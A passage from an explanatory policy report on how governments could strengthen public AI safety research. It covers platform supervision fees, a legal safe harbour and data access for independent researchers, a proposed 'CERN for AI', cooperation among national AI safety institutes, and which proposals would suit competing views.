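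The EU already charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them. Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and in September 2025 an EU court ruled that the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to set how the fee is calculated. The court left the charges in place temporarily so that the Commission could fix the error. Lawmakers planning an AI levy should expect companies to contest the details.

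#### Protection for outside researchers

University researchers can test a public chatbot without joining a government body, but the company's terms of use may forbid the methods that reveal its weaknesses. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", under which companies would promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they tested in good faith and reported their findings responsibly. Hundreds of researchers supported the proposal. Since 2022 the American Justice Department has had a related policy of not prosecuting good-faith research into computer security.

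A voluntary promise would place little burden on companies, but they could withdraw it. A law would be more dependable, though it would have to distinguish researchers from attackers who claim to be doing research. Registering researchers could help, as long as neither companies nor a hostile government could use registration to keep out critics.

A safe harbour would not let researchers see unreleased models or records of how people use a product. EU law goes further by requiring large online platforms to give approved researchers some of their internal data. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. A similar right for chatbots would give researchers the company data that Strauss and colleagues requested, but the private conversations of patients and other users would need strong protection.

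### A shared international laboratory

Some scientists and politicians want governments to pool their money in a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member states share the cost of machines that few could afford alone, and its scientists publish their results. A similar AI laboratory could offer smaller countries expertise they cannot build themselves.

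The cost depends on what the laboratory would do. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent several times CERN's annual budget on compute and infrastructure, so a laboratory that tried to build frontier models would need far more money than CERN does. One that only tested models would be much cheaper, but it would still need access from companies, and security agencies would probably withhold what they know about weapons.

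Scientists began promoting what became CERN in 1949, the founding states signed its convention in 1953, and the first accelerator started up in 1957. If negotiations for an AI laboratory started now and the project took the same eight years, it would begin work in 2034. Large projects can take much longer. The partners in ITER, an international fusion experiment in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and now expect research to begin in 2034.

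Governments would have to agree on the site, what each country would contribute, who could use the results and whether rivals could join. Security concerns would make the last decision especially difficult. H.R. 9363 would let the American centre share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, but not with those in countries that American law treats as adversaries, including China.

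Existing institutes can cooperate sooner. AISI and the American centre have already published joint assessments, and members of the international network have tried the same tests on the same models. The World Internet Conference recommends coordinating such evaluations so that countries can compare and review one another's evidence, and sharing testing tools and methods with more countries. Cooperation wouldn't give public researchers a frontier model of their own, but it could reduce duplicated work within a year or two instead of a decade.

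### Which proposals would satisfy each view

People who want governments to catch up would welcome H.R. 9363 but find it insufficient. They would want funding closer to Obernolte's $100 million, more than 15 specially paid experts, and a legal right of access like the EU's. Many would also want an official who could delay a dangerous release, which neither the bill nor OpenAI's plan provides.

Supporters of company and private leadership could accept most of OpenAI's plan. Under it, the centre would set standards for private assessors, certify them and give some of them grants, while companies would keep the final decision on releases. Tours of duty would also suit these supporters, because much of the expertise is in companies. They would find a levy harder to accept, and a government veto harder still.

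Some researchers think the comparison between government and company safety research counts the wrong work. A larger testing centre would do little for them, because the bill concentrates on national and economic security. They would gain more from public computing resources, grants for research on everyday harms, legal protection for independent testing and access to companies' data on how people use their products.

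Public computing power may be the easiest proposal for all three groups to support, as the 29–0 vote for NAIRR suggests. It takes no authority away from companies, and researchers can use it to study deceptive models or biased medical ones. But it would not settle who decides what happens when a test finds a serious danger in a model that the company still wants to release.
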